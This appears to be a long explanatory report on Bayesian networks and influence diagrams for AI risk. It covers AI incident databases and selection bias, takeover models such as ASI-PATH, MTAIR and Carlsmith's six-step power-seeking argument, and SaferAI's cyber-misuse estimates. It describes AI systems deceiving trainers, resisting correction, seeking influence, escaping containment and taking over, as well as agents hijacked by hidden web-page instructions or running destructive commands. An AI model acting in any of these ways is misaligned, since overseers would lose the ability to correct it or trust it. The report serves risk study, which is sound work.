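If the graph is already known, learning its probabilities mostly consists of counting. Suppose the chatbot company thinks its filter misses about one harmful answer in ten, but isn't very sure. It can express this opinion as a Beta(1, 9) distribution, which has the same weight as one miss and nine catches. The company then tests the filter on 20 harmful answers, and the filter misses three. Adding the new counts to the old ones gives a Beta(4, 26) distribution, with an average of

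(1 + 3) / (1 + 9 + 20) = 4/30 = 0.133.

This estimate lies between the original opinion of 0.1 and the test result of 0.15. If the company had started with Beta(10, 90), which has the same average but ten times the weight, the same 20 tests would have moved the estimate only to 0.108.

The software does this separately for every row of every table, so large tables leave few records for each row. A node with four parents of three grades each has a table of 81 rows, and 487 records spread evenly would give each row about six. In practice, some rows would get none and would keep whatever probability the analyst started with.

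Records also have blank fields. For example, the company might have 200 harmful answers from past tests, but staff noted for only 100 of them whether the request was disguised. The usual remedy is expectation-maximisation, which fills each blank with probabilities instead of a single guess.

| | Disguised | Not disguised | Not noted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter missed the answer | 12 | 4 | 20 |
| Filter caught the answer | 8 | 76 | 80 |

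The software first uses the complete records to estimate the probability of disguise at 0.2, and the filter's miss rate at 0.6 for disguised requests and 0.05 for the others. It then calculates that an incomplete record involves disguise with probability 0.75 if the filter missed the answer, and 0.095 if the filter caught it. Each of the 20 misses among the incomplete records therefore counts as three-quarters of a disguised request and one-quarter of an ordinary one, and the software splits each of the 80 catches using the 0.095 probability. Recalculating the miss rates from all 200 records gives 0.634 and 0.057. The software repeats the two steps until the figures stop changing, which takes one round in this tiny network.

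The method assumes that, given the fields that staff did fill in, whether a field is blank doesn't depend on the missing value. If staff recorded disguise whenever they noticed it and usually left the field blank otherwise, most of the blanks would be ordinary requests, but the software would still count about 23 of them as disguised.

### Learning the arrows

Some programs learn the graph by testing for independence. They start with a link between every pair of variables and delete the link if the two are independent, either outright or once certain other variables are known. In the chatbot's records, the filter and the reviewer tend to miss the same answers overall, but not among disguised requests alone or ordinary ones alone. Such a program would therefore delete the link between filter and reviewer and keep the links from each to disguise.

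Other programs give each possible graph a score, such as

score = log-likelihood − (k/2) × ln N,

where the log-likelihood measures how well the graph fits the records, k is the number of probabilities it needs, and N is the number of records. The second term discourages arrows that only fit chance patterns.

Suppose nobody recorded disguise, so the program must choose whether to add an arrow directly between the filter and the reviewer. If the records match the chatbot's true rates exactly, the arrow improves the fit by 0.0149 per record but requires one more probability, which carries a penalty. With 1,000 records, the gain of 14.9 exceeds the penalty of 3.5, so the program adds the arrow. With 100 records, the gain of 1.5 is smaller than the penalty of 2.3, so it leaves the arrow out. A small set of records can therefore make safeguards look more independent than they are.

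The score doesn't show which way the arrow should point, because P(filter) × P(reviewer | filter) always equals P(reviewer) × P(filter | reviewer) and both directions fit equally well. Longer chains have the same problem. A and C are independent once B is known if A causes B and B causes C, if C causes B and B causes A, or if B causes both A and C. More records of the same kind cannot distinguish these three graphs.

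The exception is a graph in which two separate causes share one effect. The causes are independent until the effect is known, and then they become dependent. None of the other three graphs produces this pattern, so a program can orient those two arrows, and sometimes a few others that follow from them. People have to orient the rest using experiments or knowledge of which event happens first.

### Networks learned from accident reports

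Ten variables can form about 4 × 10¹⁸ graphs without cycles, so researchers often restrict the graph's shape in advance. Two maritime studies used a tree-augmented network, in which the outcome of interest is a parent of every other variable and each of them may have one more parent. The software chooses the extra links according to how much information pairs of variables share for a given outcome.

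*Incorporation of human factors into maritime accident analysis* (Fan, Blanco-Davis and colleagues, 2020) draws on 161 investigation reports from 2012 to 2017, 109 British and 52 Canadian. The researchers read the reports themselves because existing databases contained too little detail on human factors. The outcome in their network is the type of accident, such as a collision or a grounding. The factors that mattered for every type were the ship's age, operation and condition, the stage of the voyage, and the information available to the crew.

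Cao, Wang and colleagues, in *Analysis of factors affecting the severity of marine accidents*, used seven national agencies' records of accidents between 2000 and 2019. Discarding incomplete records left 2,513, and then removing duplicates left 1,294. In their network, the type of accident and the type of ship influenced severity most, and fishing boats and other small vessels were more likely to have very serious accidents.

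People made many of the important choices before the algorithm ran. Cao and colleagues used expert knowledge to decide which factors to include, and the tree-augmented shape fixed the direction of most arrows, so an arrow from accident type to ship age doesn't mean that one causes the other. Fan and colleagues argue that learning from data involves less subjective bias than asking experts. That is probably true of the probabilities, but agencies chose which accidents to investigate, and investigators chose what to write down. Cao and colleagues cite a European count of 22,532 marine accidents between 2014 and 2020 alone, so their 1,294 reports are a small and probably unusual selection.

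Both teams ran sensitivity analyses, which measure how much the result changes when one factor changes. Fan and colleagues also checked their network against accident records. Such a check can show whether a network distinguishes collisions from groundings, but not how likely a ship is to have either, because the records contain no safe voyages.

### Why incident-only records create false links

Suppose an AI agent uses tools such as a browser to carry out 1,000 tasks. In one task in ten, a web page contains a hidden malicious instruction. Independently of that, the agent misunderstands its user in one task in ten. Either problem always causes an incident.

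| | Agent misunderstands | Agent understands |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instruction | 10 | 90 |
| No hidden instruction | 90 | 810 |

An incident database would contain 190 of these tasks and omit the 810 in which nothing went wrong. Hidden instructions appear in 100 of the 190 incidents (53%), but in only ten of the 100 incidents that involve a misunderstanding (10%). A learning program would find a strong link between the two causes and draw an arrow between them, although they are unrelated. Someone reading the network might conclude that misunderstandings protect the agent against hidden instructions.

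The link appears because every incident in the database had at least one cause, so if the agent understood its user, a hidden instruction must have been responsible. Collecting more incidents strengthens the apparent evidence for the false arrow.

Analysts can avoid this by adding a node for the incident itself, with an arrow from each cause, and recording that it occurred in every case. The network then explains the pattern without a link between the causes. However, this assumes that the causes are independent, which the records cannot confirm because the same 190 incidents are consistent with different numbers of trouble-free tasks. If there were 8,100 trouble-free tasks instead of 810, the two problems would occur together about eight times as often as chance predicts, and if there were 90, less than a third as often.

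*Data-driven Bayesian networks for risk scenario mapping of Falls from height accidents* calculates its network's probabilities from 368 accident reports, and one node represents whether a fall occurred. If every report describes a fall, that node is "true" in all 368, and the reports don't show how often the same working conditions led to no accident. Association rule mining, which searches for factors that often appear together, has the same weakness when it uses only accident records. *An integrated analysis method for critical human factors and paths* combines association rule mining with a Bayesian network to study accidents in chemical storage.

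The missing tasks also make it impossible to calculate a rate. The 190 incidents would be a rate of 19% if the agent did 1,000 tasks and 0.019% if it did a million. Aviation has the same problem with voluntary reports. NASA says that those in its Aviation Safety Reporting System cannot be used to estimate total frequency (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026, *The Agent Incident Registry*).

### What the AI incident databases contain

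The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near-harms, had reached incident number 1618 by the end of July 2026. Its editor added 148 of those incidents in three months (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). Some of the growth reflects his own research. After noticing reports of manipulated videos around Kosovo's election, he searched earlier local news and added a cluster of cases from there. He warns against treating such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

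The database offers several sets of labels for the type of harm, the system's purpose and the technical cause of failure. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) reports that no set has been applied to every incident. In 2024, only 214 incidents had labels from the database's main harm taxonomy, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024).

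The MIT AI Incident Tracker fills this gap by using a language model to label each incident's cause, type of risk and severity across 13 categories of harm. It covers 1,600 incidents, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*. The team has spot-checked the labels but has not finished validating them systematically. The tracker takes its incidents from the AI Incident Database, so combining the two would add labels but no new cases. The OECD's monitor groups news articles into incidents and hazards, and records harm, severity, location and the people affected. Both the monitor and the AI Incident Database rely on news reports, as Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) point out in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, so they miss harms that journalists never heard about.

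None of these databases consistently records whether a safeguard worked, which is the information a risk network most needs. Kumar and colleagues built the Agent Incident Registry partly to fix this. It contains 487 records of AI agents and related systems, but for 390 of them the sources don't describe what happened to the safeguards. People seldom report safeguards that held, so the missing values aren't random and expectation-maximisation is unlikely to help. The tools available to the agent are unknown in all 487 records. Kumar and colleagues also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, a conflict of interest that could affect which cases they collected and how they labelled them.

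The registry is an example of how selection can create a convincing pattern. A generative AI system took the action in question in 336 of its records. The table lists how many of these involved harm to a real person or organisation.

| System's independence | All records | Attacks and failures in real use | Flaws disclosed or demonstrated by researchers and others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 7 of 83 (8%) | 6 of 7 | 1 of 76 |
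| Needs approval for actions | 2 of 25 (8%) | 2 of 2 | 0 of 23 |
| Semi-autonomous | 40 of 169 (24%) | 40 of 52 | 0 of 117 |
| Fully autonomous | 32 of 59 (54%) | 30 of 33 | 2 of 26 |

In the first column of figures, more independent systems appear to do more harm, and a program given only independence and harm would link the two. But at every level of independence, most records from real use involve harm and hardly any disclosed flaws do. Most of the pattern arises because the records on assistants are nearly all disclosed flaws. More independent systems may still be more dangerous, but these records can't show whether they are. The overall share of records with harm also depends on the source of the reports. One research website supplied 75 of the 336 records, and leaving it out raises the share from 24% to 31%.

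It is often unclear how much AI contributed to an incident. Many titles in the AI Incident Database include phrases such as "purportedly AI-generated". Jackson and colleagues add that catalogues of software vulnerabilities typically don't record AI's part in an attack, even where other sources confirm it. A network could account for this uncertainty by giving each record a probability that AI was involved, much as expectation-maximisation does with missing values, but someone would have to justify those probabilities. Jackson and colleagues also expect attacks without AI to become hard to find as attackers adopt it for routine work. Records would then provide no baseline for measuring what AI added, and researchers might have to run experiments with recruited participants.

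No published work from 2025 or 2026 appears to have fitted a Bayesian network to any of the three main databases. The review of incident analysis by Sidhu and colleagues mentions none, although it cites a fault-tree analysis that used a language model to suggest causes from incident reports. The closest machine-learning work is probably *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025), which matches new reports to incidents already in the AI Incident Database. Networks of AI misuse have instead started from written scenarios, as in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025).

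### Better uses for AI incident records

Incident records can show that a network lacks a node, even if they cannot supply its probability. Kumar and colleagues compared their registry with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 tests for AI agents, each involving an attacker's hidden instruction. The registry contains 92 failures with no attacker, 87 of which caused real harm, including cases where agents ran destructive commands. A modeller who had based a network on the tests would see from one such case that the network needed a node for another cause.

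For probabilities, a company's own logs are more promising, because they include the requests that caused no harm. The company doesn't have to examine all of them. It could compare its incidents with a random sample of all requests, a design that epidemiologists use to study rare diseases. In the chatbot example, disguise is present in 84.1% of harmful cases and 10% of all requests. A disguised request is therefore

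(0.841 / 0.159) ÷ (0.1 / 0.9) ≈ 48

times as likely to lead to harm as an ordinary one. To turn this ratio into rates, the company also needs the total numbers of requests and incidents.

The logs would still leave out harm that nobody noticed. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. If disguise also makes harm harder to notice afterwards, the true ratio is higher than 48. The company could estimate how much higher by planting known harmful answers, some of them disguised, and counting how many its staff and monitors find.

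## What do the influence-diagram models of transformative AI risk contain, and what have they produced?

Researchers who model the risk of AI taking control away from humanity have no past cases to count, so they have built their graphs from published arguments and taken any numbers from expert opinion. They study transformative AI, which would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. They never seem to have assigned a full set of probabilities to MTAIR, the largest of their models. The one model that did produce figures is built around a chain of only six conditions.

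### ASI-PATH: a fault tree with interventions attached

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree for one scenario and added decision nodes for measures that might prevent it. They named the model ASI-PATH, after artificial superintelligence, an AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. In the scenario, people build a "seed AI" that can improve its own software or hardware. It produces more and more intelligent successors, a process known as takeoff, until one of them gains a decisive strategic advantage, which means enough power to dominate the world. The top event is that this superintelligence causes a global catastrophe, and it requires all six of these conditions:

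- Superintelligence through self-improvement is possible.
- Somebody builds a seed AI.
- Containment fails.
- Human attempts to give the AI safe goals fail.
- The AI does not make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters the AI from acting unsafely.

Barrett and Baum break three of these down further. A seed AI could have a new design or emulate a whole human brain, and the tree has a third branch for anything else. Emulation requires scanning a brain, translating the scan into digital form and simulating the result.

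The containment branch covers measures to limit takeoff and measures to contain a superintelligence that already exists. Barrett and Baum describe the gate between them in two incompatible ways. They first write that containment fails if either kind of measure fails (an OR gate), and then that the AI gains its advantage if it takes off and nobody contains it (an AND gate). The second version fits the rest of the model, because a superintelligence that never arises does not need to be contained. If each kind of measure failed independently with probability 0.5, the probability that containment fails would be 0.75 with an OR gate and 0.25 with an AND gate.

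The branch for safe goals distinguishes three approaches: mathematical proof before launch, training the AI towards safe goals during takeoff, and anything else. Each can fail in five ways: nobody tries it, the theory is wrong, the implementation is wrong, an adversary interferes, or something else happens. Each failure can occur before or during takeoff, so the branch has 30 endpoints. The diagram shows the repeated parts only once, as modules, much like the reusable classes in Koller and Pfeffer's networks.

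Barrett and Baum also drew this branch a second way, by safety measure, and labelled two of its gates "AND/OR?" because it was unclear which type was right. One of these gates joins four measures built into the seed AI: safe goals, stable goals, openness to training during takeoff, and any others. If any one measure is enough to make the AI safe, the gate is an AND, because all four must fail before the AI is unsafe. If the AI needs all four, a single failure makes it unsafe and the gate is an OR. If each measure fails independently with probability 0.3, the AND gate gives 0.3⁴ ≈ 0.008 and the OR gate gives 1 − 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.76. There is little point in refining the 0.3 until more is known about the gate. Barrett and Baum suggest assigning a probability to each version. A Bayesian network can do this with one extra parent node that has a state for each gate type, and at even odds the probability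 that the measures fail to make the AI safe is 0.38.

The decision nodes represent five interventions: having boards review risky research, encouraging safety research, enhancing human abilities, confining the AI, and using some AIs to restrain others. An intervention has a separate arrow to each event it might affect, so its effect can vary by event. For example, a review board might influence a large dedicated project more than an AI that emerges from existing computer networks.

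The diagram shows only some of these effects. Human enhancement has arrows to the nodes for slow takeoff, where it would help people keep up with the AI, but no arrow to the creation of a seed AI, although Barrett and Baum point out that enhanced humans might build an unsafe one. They give no probabilities or costs and describe no value node, so ASI-PATH cannot rank the interventions.

### From a map of disagreements to MTAIR

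Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah mapped what researchers disagreed about in AI alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to do what its overseers intend. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's notice *Rohin Shah Publishes "Clarifying Some Key Hypotheses in AI Alignment"* (2019) describes their diagram as a map of controversial hypotheses and how they relate to one another. This differs from a fault tree, which requires the person drawing it to decide what causes what.

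Many of the boxes in the map are questions, such as whether the first AI with general human-level ability will behave like a single agent pursuing goals. If it will, it is more plausible that a superintelligence will resist correction, which strengthens the case for near-proof of safety before launch. Answering no favours a future of many specialised AI services, in which people could correct mistakes as they appeared. The arrows represent evidence or loose relations and have no numbers. Cottier and Shah left out some premises that they considered uncontroversial among AI safety researchers, so the map is less useful for finding where an outside sceptic would object.

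The MTAIR project aimed to extend this map into a quantitative model. David Manheim, Daniel Eth and Aryeh Englander led it, at first with a year's funding from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)* (Manheim, 2021) collects eight posts by team members about a preliminary version of the model. A summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project*, appeared in 2022.

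The team built the model in Analytica, where a node can be a module with its own graph inside. The arrows don't have to run from cause to effect. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is, roughly, AI that can do almost all economically important mental work.

| Part | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Inputs | Progress in hardware, neuroscience and AI; the race to build HLMI; analogies such as human evolution |
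| Intermediate modules | How and when HLMI arrives; how fast its abilities then grow; whether training produces an AI with a goal of its own; whether safety research succeeds |
| Conditions for failure | Misaligned HLMI; decisive strategic advantage; influence-seeking behaviour |
| Outputs | Catastrophe caused by a project that gains a decisive strategic advantage; loss of control without any such project |

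### One path through MTAIR

An HLMI that resists correction becomes more likely if research on corrigibility, which aims at AI that accepts correction, fails. Whether people can still stop its dangerous behaviour depends on how well it hides that behaviour and how quickly its abilities grow. If they can't, they can no longer "correct course as we go", in the team's words. In the model, HLMI counts as misaligned if it exists, nobody aligned it in advance, and nobody can correct it along the way.

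The first of the two outputs requires the leading AI project to gain a decisive strategic advantage, in addition to misalignment. To gain that advantage, the project needs the ability and a motive, and governments, laws and rival AI systems must fail to prevent it. The project might get the ability by joining a coalition, acting before competitors exist or overpowering them later. The motive might come from an AI that seeks influence or from people who direct the AI to take over.

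One submodule considers a takeover by economic growth alone, in which the project grows until it accounts for more than half of world output. The submodule compares the time this takes with the project's lead over its rivals. In an invented example, a project starts at 0.1% of world output and doubles every month while the rest of the economy does not grow. It passes 50% after ten months. If it doubled every year instead, it would take ten years, so a two-year lead would not be enough.

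Misalignment and strategic advantage share some causes. Fast growth in an AI's abilities leaves less time to correct the AI and increases the leader's advantage. An AI that deceives its trainers is harder to catch and more likely to seek influence. Suppose fast growth has a probability of 0.2 and is the only link between misalignment and strategic advantage.

| | Fast growth | Slow growth | Overall |
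|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned HLMI | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Strategic advantage | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| Both | 0.3 | 0.005 | 0.064 |

With these invented numbers, multiplying the two overall probabilities would give 0.028, less than half the correct figure. MTAIR's graph shows such links even without numbers, which is probably its most useful feature.

The second output, loss of control, has three versions. In the first, many AI systems might pursue imperfect substitutes for what people want until civilisation goes irreversibly off course. In the second, misaligned systems that seek influence might jointly take power. In the third, AI might give people and groups what they want, but competition among those people and groups destroys most of what they value. In the model, the first two versions also depend on society having come to rely on AI.

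The team acknowledged that this part of the model was more binary than they thought justified, left out recovery from a temporary loss of control, and could not represent a world in which only some AI systems are aligned. If people regained control after half of all such losses, leaving out recovery would double the estimated probability of a permanent loss. A time-sliced network could include a "temporarily lost" state, but someone would have to estimate how often people recover from it.

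### What happened to MTAIR's numbers

The team planned to ask experts for probabilities and run the model many times with values drawn from their answers. Manheim (2021) explained in *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks* that they began with a sorting task because experts might mean different things by high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), in which case they would be answering different questions when they forecast its arrival. Participants receive cards with AI safety terms on them, group the cards, add any that are missing, and explain their choices.

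When Manheim described this procedure, the team had tried it among themselves but not with outside experts, and had not found a clear way to summarise the results. Englander wrote in a forum comment, apparently about MTAIR, that they had not yet done much of the quantitative part or the formal elicitation. No results from outside experts appear to have been published since. The 2022 report describes software that "can incorporate probability estimates", which does not mean that it already did.

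MTAIR's own posts from 2021 describe quantitative elicitation as a plan, but *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, a chapter of a 2025 thesis by Valentin Meyer, lists structured expert interviews about probabilities among the steps the project carried out.

### Is MTAIR a Bayesian network?

In a December 2021 forum thread, *Who is working on structured crowd forecasting?*, David Johnston asked how well MTAIR's "big Bayesian network approach" was working. Manheim replied that the team had considered large Bayesian networks but chose Analytica instead. He argued that networks need too many probabilities from experts and usually require the modeller to divide quantities into discrete levels. The modeller must also commit to conditional independence assumptions, and may have to redo large parts of the network if an assumption proves wrong.

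A commenter followed up by pointing out that MTAIR would become a Bayesian network anyway once its graph had conditional probabilities. The reply was that Analytica is more flexible because its nodes can hold real numbers, formulas and the views of different experts, although it cannot pass evidence freely through the graph.

The follow-up comment was right about the mathematics, because the nodes of a Bayesian network can contain formulas as well as tables. Changing the software does not remove the independence assumptions either, since Analytica samples two unconnected quantities independently unless the modeller specifies a correlation. But the version of MTAIR published in 2021 was still mainly a qualitative map that somebody could turn into a Bayesian network.

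The two kinds of software differ in use because Analytica calculates forwards, from inputs to outputs. It could give the chatbot's probability of harm directly. But to find how likely a harmful case was to involve a disguised request, an analyst would have to keep only the few simulated runs that ended in harm. In MTAIR, evidence that an AI had deceived its trainers would change the nodes downstream of deception. It would not automatically change the earlier assumptions about how training works, even though it would test those most directly.

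### Carlsmith's argument in Analytica

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* offered the modellers something simpler to quantify. It divides the risk into six propositions, which he assessed for the period up to 2070:

1. It will be possible to build AI systems with advanced abilities that can plan and understand their strategic situation.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
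3. It will be much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build superficially useful ones that do.
4. Some of these power-seeking systems will cause large-scale damage after deployment.
5. People will fail to stop them from taking over completely.
6. The takeover will destroy humanity's potential or severely curtail it.

Each probability is conditional on the earlier propositions being true, so the product of all six is the probability of catastrophe, which Carlsmith estimated at 5%. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* (2023), part of the MTAIR project, turned his argument into an interactive Analytica model with roughly 150 objects.

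The model also includes risk estimates from AI safety researchers who reviewed Carlsmith's report at the request of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. The article gives their median estimate as 9.15%. The model fits a probability distribution to their answers to show how widely they differed. Under this distribution, about 10% of experts would put the risk above 17%, and about 5% would put it above 27%. The reviewers were a small, selected group, and the article dates their reviews to August 2022, before the release of ChatGPT.

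Some reviewers have no total, recorded in the model as "null", because they were reluctant to accept Carlsmith's way of dividing up the problem. The median therefore leaves out the reviewers who disagreed most fundamentally with the structure, and readers can't tell from it whether their figures would have been higher or lower.

The fitted distribution also treats a reviewer's answers to the six questions as independent, although the article acknowledges that they are probably correlated. Suppose there were only two questions, and half the reviewers answered 0.9 to both while the other half answered 0.1 to both. The product of the two answers would be 0.81 for half the reviewers and 0.01 for the rest, with an average of 0.41. If the model fits each question separately and draws the answers independently, the product is 0.81 only a quarter of the time, and the average falls to 0.25. If pessimistic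 reviewers tended to be pessimistic on every question, the article's figures understate how many reviewers thought the risk was high.

The article is also inconsistent about the distribution. According to a later passage, half of experts fall below 1% and a tenth above 15%. The first figure is hard to reconcile with the reviewers' median of 9.15%. The passages may use different selections of reviewers, and the independence assumption may explain some of the gap.

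Adding uncertainty can make the risk look smaller by lowering the median, even when the mean stays the same. When the model spreads each of Carlsmith's six estimates over a wider range, the median total drops from 5% to about 0.75%, but the mean hardly changes. In the two-question example, with independent answers of 0.1 or 0.9, the median total is 0.09 and the mean is still 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If *survival* instead requires two things to go right, each with a probability of 0.1 or 0.9, the median probability of catastrophe is 0.91 and the mean is 0.75. The same uncertainty can therefore produce a reassuring or an alarming median, depending on whether the analyst lists the conditions for catastrophe or for survival. The mean is the relevant figure for deciding how much to spend on prevention.

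### Weighing the argument against its track record

Carlsmith's argument may be wrong in a way that none of its six probabilities reflects, so the model combines his "inside view", which works through the causes, with "outside views", which compare the conclusion with similar cases. One outside view is that AI might displace humans through intelligence, as humans displaced other species. Others are based on how often people have wrongly predicted human extinction, how accurate long-range forecasts have been, how often new technologies have failed to transform society as expected, and how likely it is that the present century is the most important in history.

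Users enter the probability of catastrophe that they think these considerations support. They then choose how heavily the inside view should count compared with the outside view, which has a fixed weight of 1. As a simple illustration, take 9.15% for the inside view and an invented 2% for the outside view. A weighted average with three times as much weight on the inside view is

(3 × 0.0915 + 1 × 0.02) / 4 = 0.074.

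With equal weights, the result is 0.056. Participants in a later workshop recommended equal weights, which gave the outside view more influence than the model's default settings. The choice of weights affects the result about as much as a substantial change to one of Carlsmith's propositions, but evidence for a weight is much harder to find than evidence for a claim about AI.

### AMTAIR: extracting networks with language models

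Meyer (2025), in *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, estimates that turning an argument into a model by hand takes 200 to 400 hours of expert time. Meyer presents AMTAIR, a system that uses language models to do most of this work in minutes.

The extraction has two stages. First, the language model rewrites a text as an indented outline in an existing notation called ArgDown, with each claim above the claims that influence it. Second, the system adds each claim's possible states and probabilities in an extended notation that Meyer calls BayesDown. Other software then builds a Bayesian network from the result. Separating the stages lets a person correct the structure before the system adds probabilities.

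Meyer reports that AMTAIR successfully extracted Carlsmith's argument, but he calls the extraction imperfect and the validation preliminary, and the thesis's abstract gives no error rate. Carlsmith's report is an unusually easy test because it states its propositions and probabilities one by one. A more informative test would have several people independently turn a less explicit essay into networks, then check whether AMTAIR's network differed from theirs more than theirs differed from one another.

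Two examples in Meyer's chapter show why the numbers need checking. He lists six probabilities for Carlsmith's argument and a total of 5%, but the six multiply to 6.4%. To illustrate BayesDown, he gives catastrophe a probability of 5% overall, 95% if humanity loses control and 0.1% if it does not. He puts the loss of control at 20%. The last three figures imply

0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.001 = 0.191,

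or 19%. Neither example is evidence of AMTAIR's accuracy, since Meyer doesn't present them as test results. But a file in this format can evidently contain two incompatible answers to the same question. An automatic check could catch the contradiction, and a user would still have to decide which number the original author meant.

Mistakes in the structure would be harder to detect. ArgDown normally shows which claims support which, but AMTAIR uses it to show what causes what. If the language model mistakes evidence of danger, such as a survey in which experts express alarm about AI, for a cause of it, the network may wrongly imply that reducing the experts' alarm would reduce the risk. A faithful extraction will also leave out any common cause that the source text doesn't mention, such as fast progress that would weaken several safeguards at once.

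### Have the models resolved any disagreements?

The 2023 model shows where the reviewers of Carlsmith's report disagreed. Their probabilities that the relevant AI systems would be feasible in time were spread almost evenly from 0 to 1, but nearly all of them gave probabilities close to 1 that a completed takeover would be catastrophic. The overall risk estimate is the product of the probabilities for each proposition, so raising the feasibility probability from 0.2 to 0.8 quadruples the estimate, while raising the catastrophe probability from 0.9 to 1 increases it by only a ninth. Further argument among these reviewers about whether a takeover would be catastrophic would therefore have changed their overall estimates little.

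But some disagreements may not be about any particular node. The article describes a forecasting tournament in which superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of accurate forecasts) and AI safety experts discussed the risk. The two groups agreed on many predictions about future AI but still disagreed about the danger. The article suggests that the superforecasters distrusted long, abstract arguments in general. The Analytica model can represent that distrust through the weight on the outside view, but the two sides can't use the model to settle what the weight should be.

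Workshop participants also found problems with the propositions. They discussed an AI that gains power quietly, through manipulation and economic pressure. Such a takeover might never cause the large-scale damage that the fourth proposition requires, in which case the chain would give it no probability. They considered the term "advanced capabilities" too vague and wanted to replace it with measurable skills such as hacking. Such changes would make the old estimates hard to reuse, because the reviewers had answered different questions.

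The article cites a dispute over old oil platforms off Santa Barbara, California, as a precedent for what modelling can achieve. Environmental groups, oil companies, fishermen and government agencies had argued for decades about how to decommission the platforms. After a model focused the discussion on specific assumptions and options, 20 of 22 organisations agreed on a plan, which became state law. However, they had a definite decision to make and could compare the consequences of each option. ASI-PATH lists interventions without their costs or effects, and Carlsmith's six propositions include no options to choose between. None of the AI models appears to have led to a comparable agreement.

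## How are Bayesian networks used to estimate the risk of AI misuse?

Two groups have proposed Bayesian networks for AI misuse, and both start with cyberattacks. SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, has estimated how much more cyberattacks would cost victims each year if the attackers had help from AI. Its networks are so simple that an event tree would give the same estimates. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, want to use networks to decide whether the risk from an AI model has crossed a set threshold. Their network has a richer structure but has not yet produced results.

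### SaferAI's six steps

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe SaferAI's general method. They intend it for biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control as well, but have tested it mainly on cyberattacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* contains the cyber models themselves. The steps are:

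1. Choose scenarios, each of which combines an attacker, a target and a type of attack.
2. Break each scenario into four quantities: the number of attackers, the attacks each one launches per year, the probability that an attack succeeds, and the damage it does if it succeeds.
3. Estimate these quantities for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help.
4. Choose benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) that show how capable an AI system is.
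5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve benchmark tasks of a given difficulty.
6. Combine the answers by random sampling.

The four quantities multiply together:

expected annual loss = attackers × attacks per attacker × P(success) × damage per success.

In the estimate for ransomware attacks on small firms without AI, ten criminal groups each make 200 attacks a year. Each attack has a 6.4% chance of success, and each successful attack causes about $0.8 million of damage. The total damage is 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million, or about $102 million a year.

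Even these baseline figures are uncertain. The damage figure assumes an average ransom of $550,000, although SaferAI's sources differed by a factor of about five. It also assumes that 30% of victims pay. In one industry survey at least 56% did, and using 56% would raise the damage per attack by about 18%. As a check, the team scaled up the model's ransom payments to cover all similar criminals and got about $600 million a year, compared with a published estimate of $813 million for 2024. This rough agreement makes a gross error in the total less likely, but not in its parts, because half as many attackers with twice the success rate would give the same total.

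The method is also biased towards familiar attacks. If nobody yet attempts a certain kind of attack, the baseline number of attackers is zero, and it stays zero however much AI assistance multiplies it.

### Breaking an attack into steps

SaferAI estimates the probability that an attack succeeds from the attack's steps, which it takes from the 14 tactics in the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue. A tactic becomes a step only if failing at it would end the attack. Some steps are split further into methods. When two methods each work half the time, the step succeeds with probability 0.75 if the attacker can try both and 0.5 if the attacker has to pick one.

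In these models, each step of an attack either succeeds or fails, and the attack succeeds only if every step does. The models therefore cannot represent a partial success, such as stealing some of a company's data before someone notices. If attackers use the same tactic several times, experts give one probability that covers all the occasions. This means experts answer fewer questions, but each question is harder.

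### From benchmark scores to risk

SaferAI uses two benchmarks. Cybench consists of exercises from hacking competitions, and BountyBench consists of real software flaws that people reported for a reward. Each benchmark is a node in the network, and its state is the hardest task that the AI system can solve. Arrows run from the benchmarks to the quantities that experts thought AI might change, such as the number of attackers (from BountyBench) and the cost of recovery (from Cybench).

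Some of these links are weak. Neither benchmark tests whether AI can write a persuasive email or negotiate a ransom, so experts had to guess at those abilities from a system's performance on technical tasks.

The node also requires a strict order of difficulty, which real AI systems don't follow. An OpenAI system based on the o3 model solved five BountyBench tasks, which the team had ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty out of 47. These ranks add up to 113. The team treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks, because the ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105 and including 15 would exceed 113. The system had solved only two of those 14, along with three much harder tasks that the network treats as unsolved. It isn't clear whether this makes the estimated risk too high or too low.

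### Human and simulated experts

SaferAI ran a Delphi study to link benchmark scores to the four quantities. In a Delphi study, experts make estimates separately, discuss them and then revise them. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts SaferAI approached agreed to take part. The study covered only the scenario of ransomware attacks on small firms, which has ten quantities to estimate when each step and type of damage is counted separately. The experts estimated each quantity at five levels of AI ability, so each of them answered 50 questions per round. For each question, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two.

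For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI used simulated experts. The team gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic, five descriptions of cybersecurity specialists and asked it to answer as each of them. A second round of estimates made little difference, so the team used only one round. One human expert then checked the answers for implausible values.

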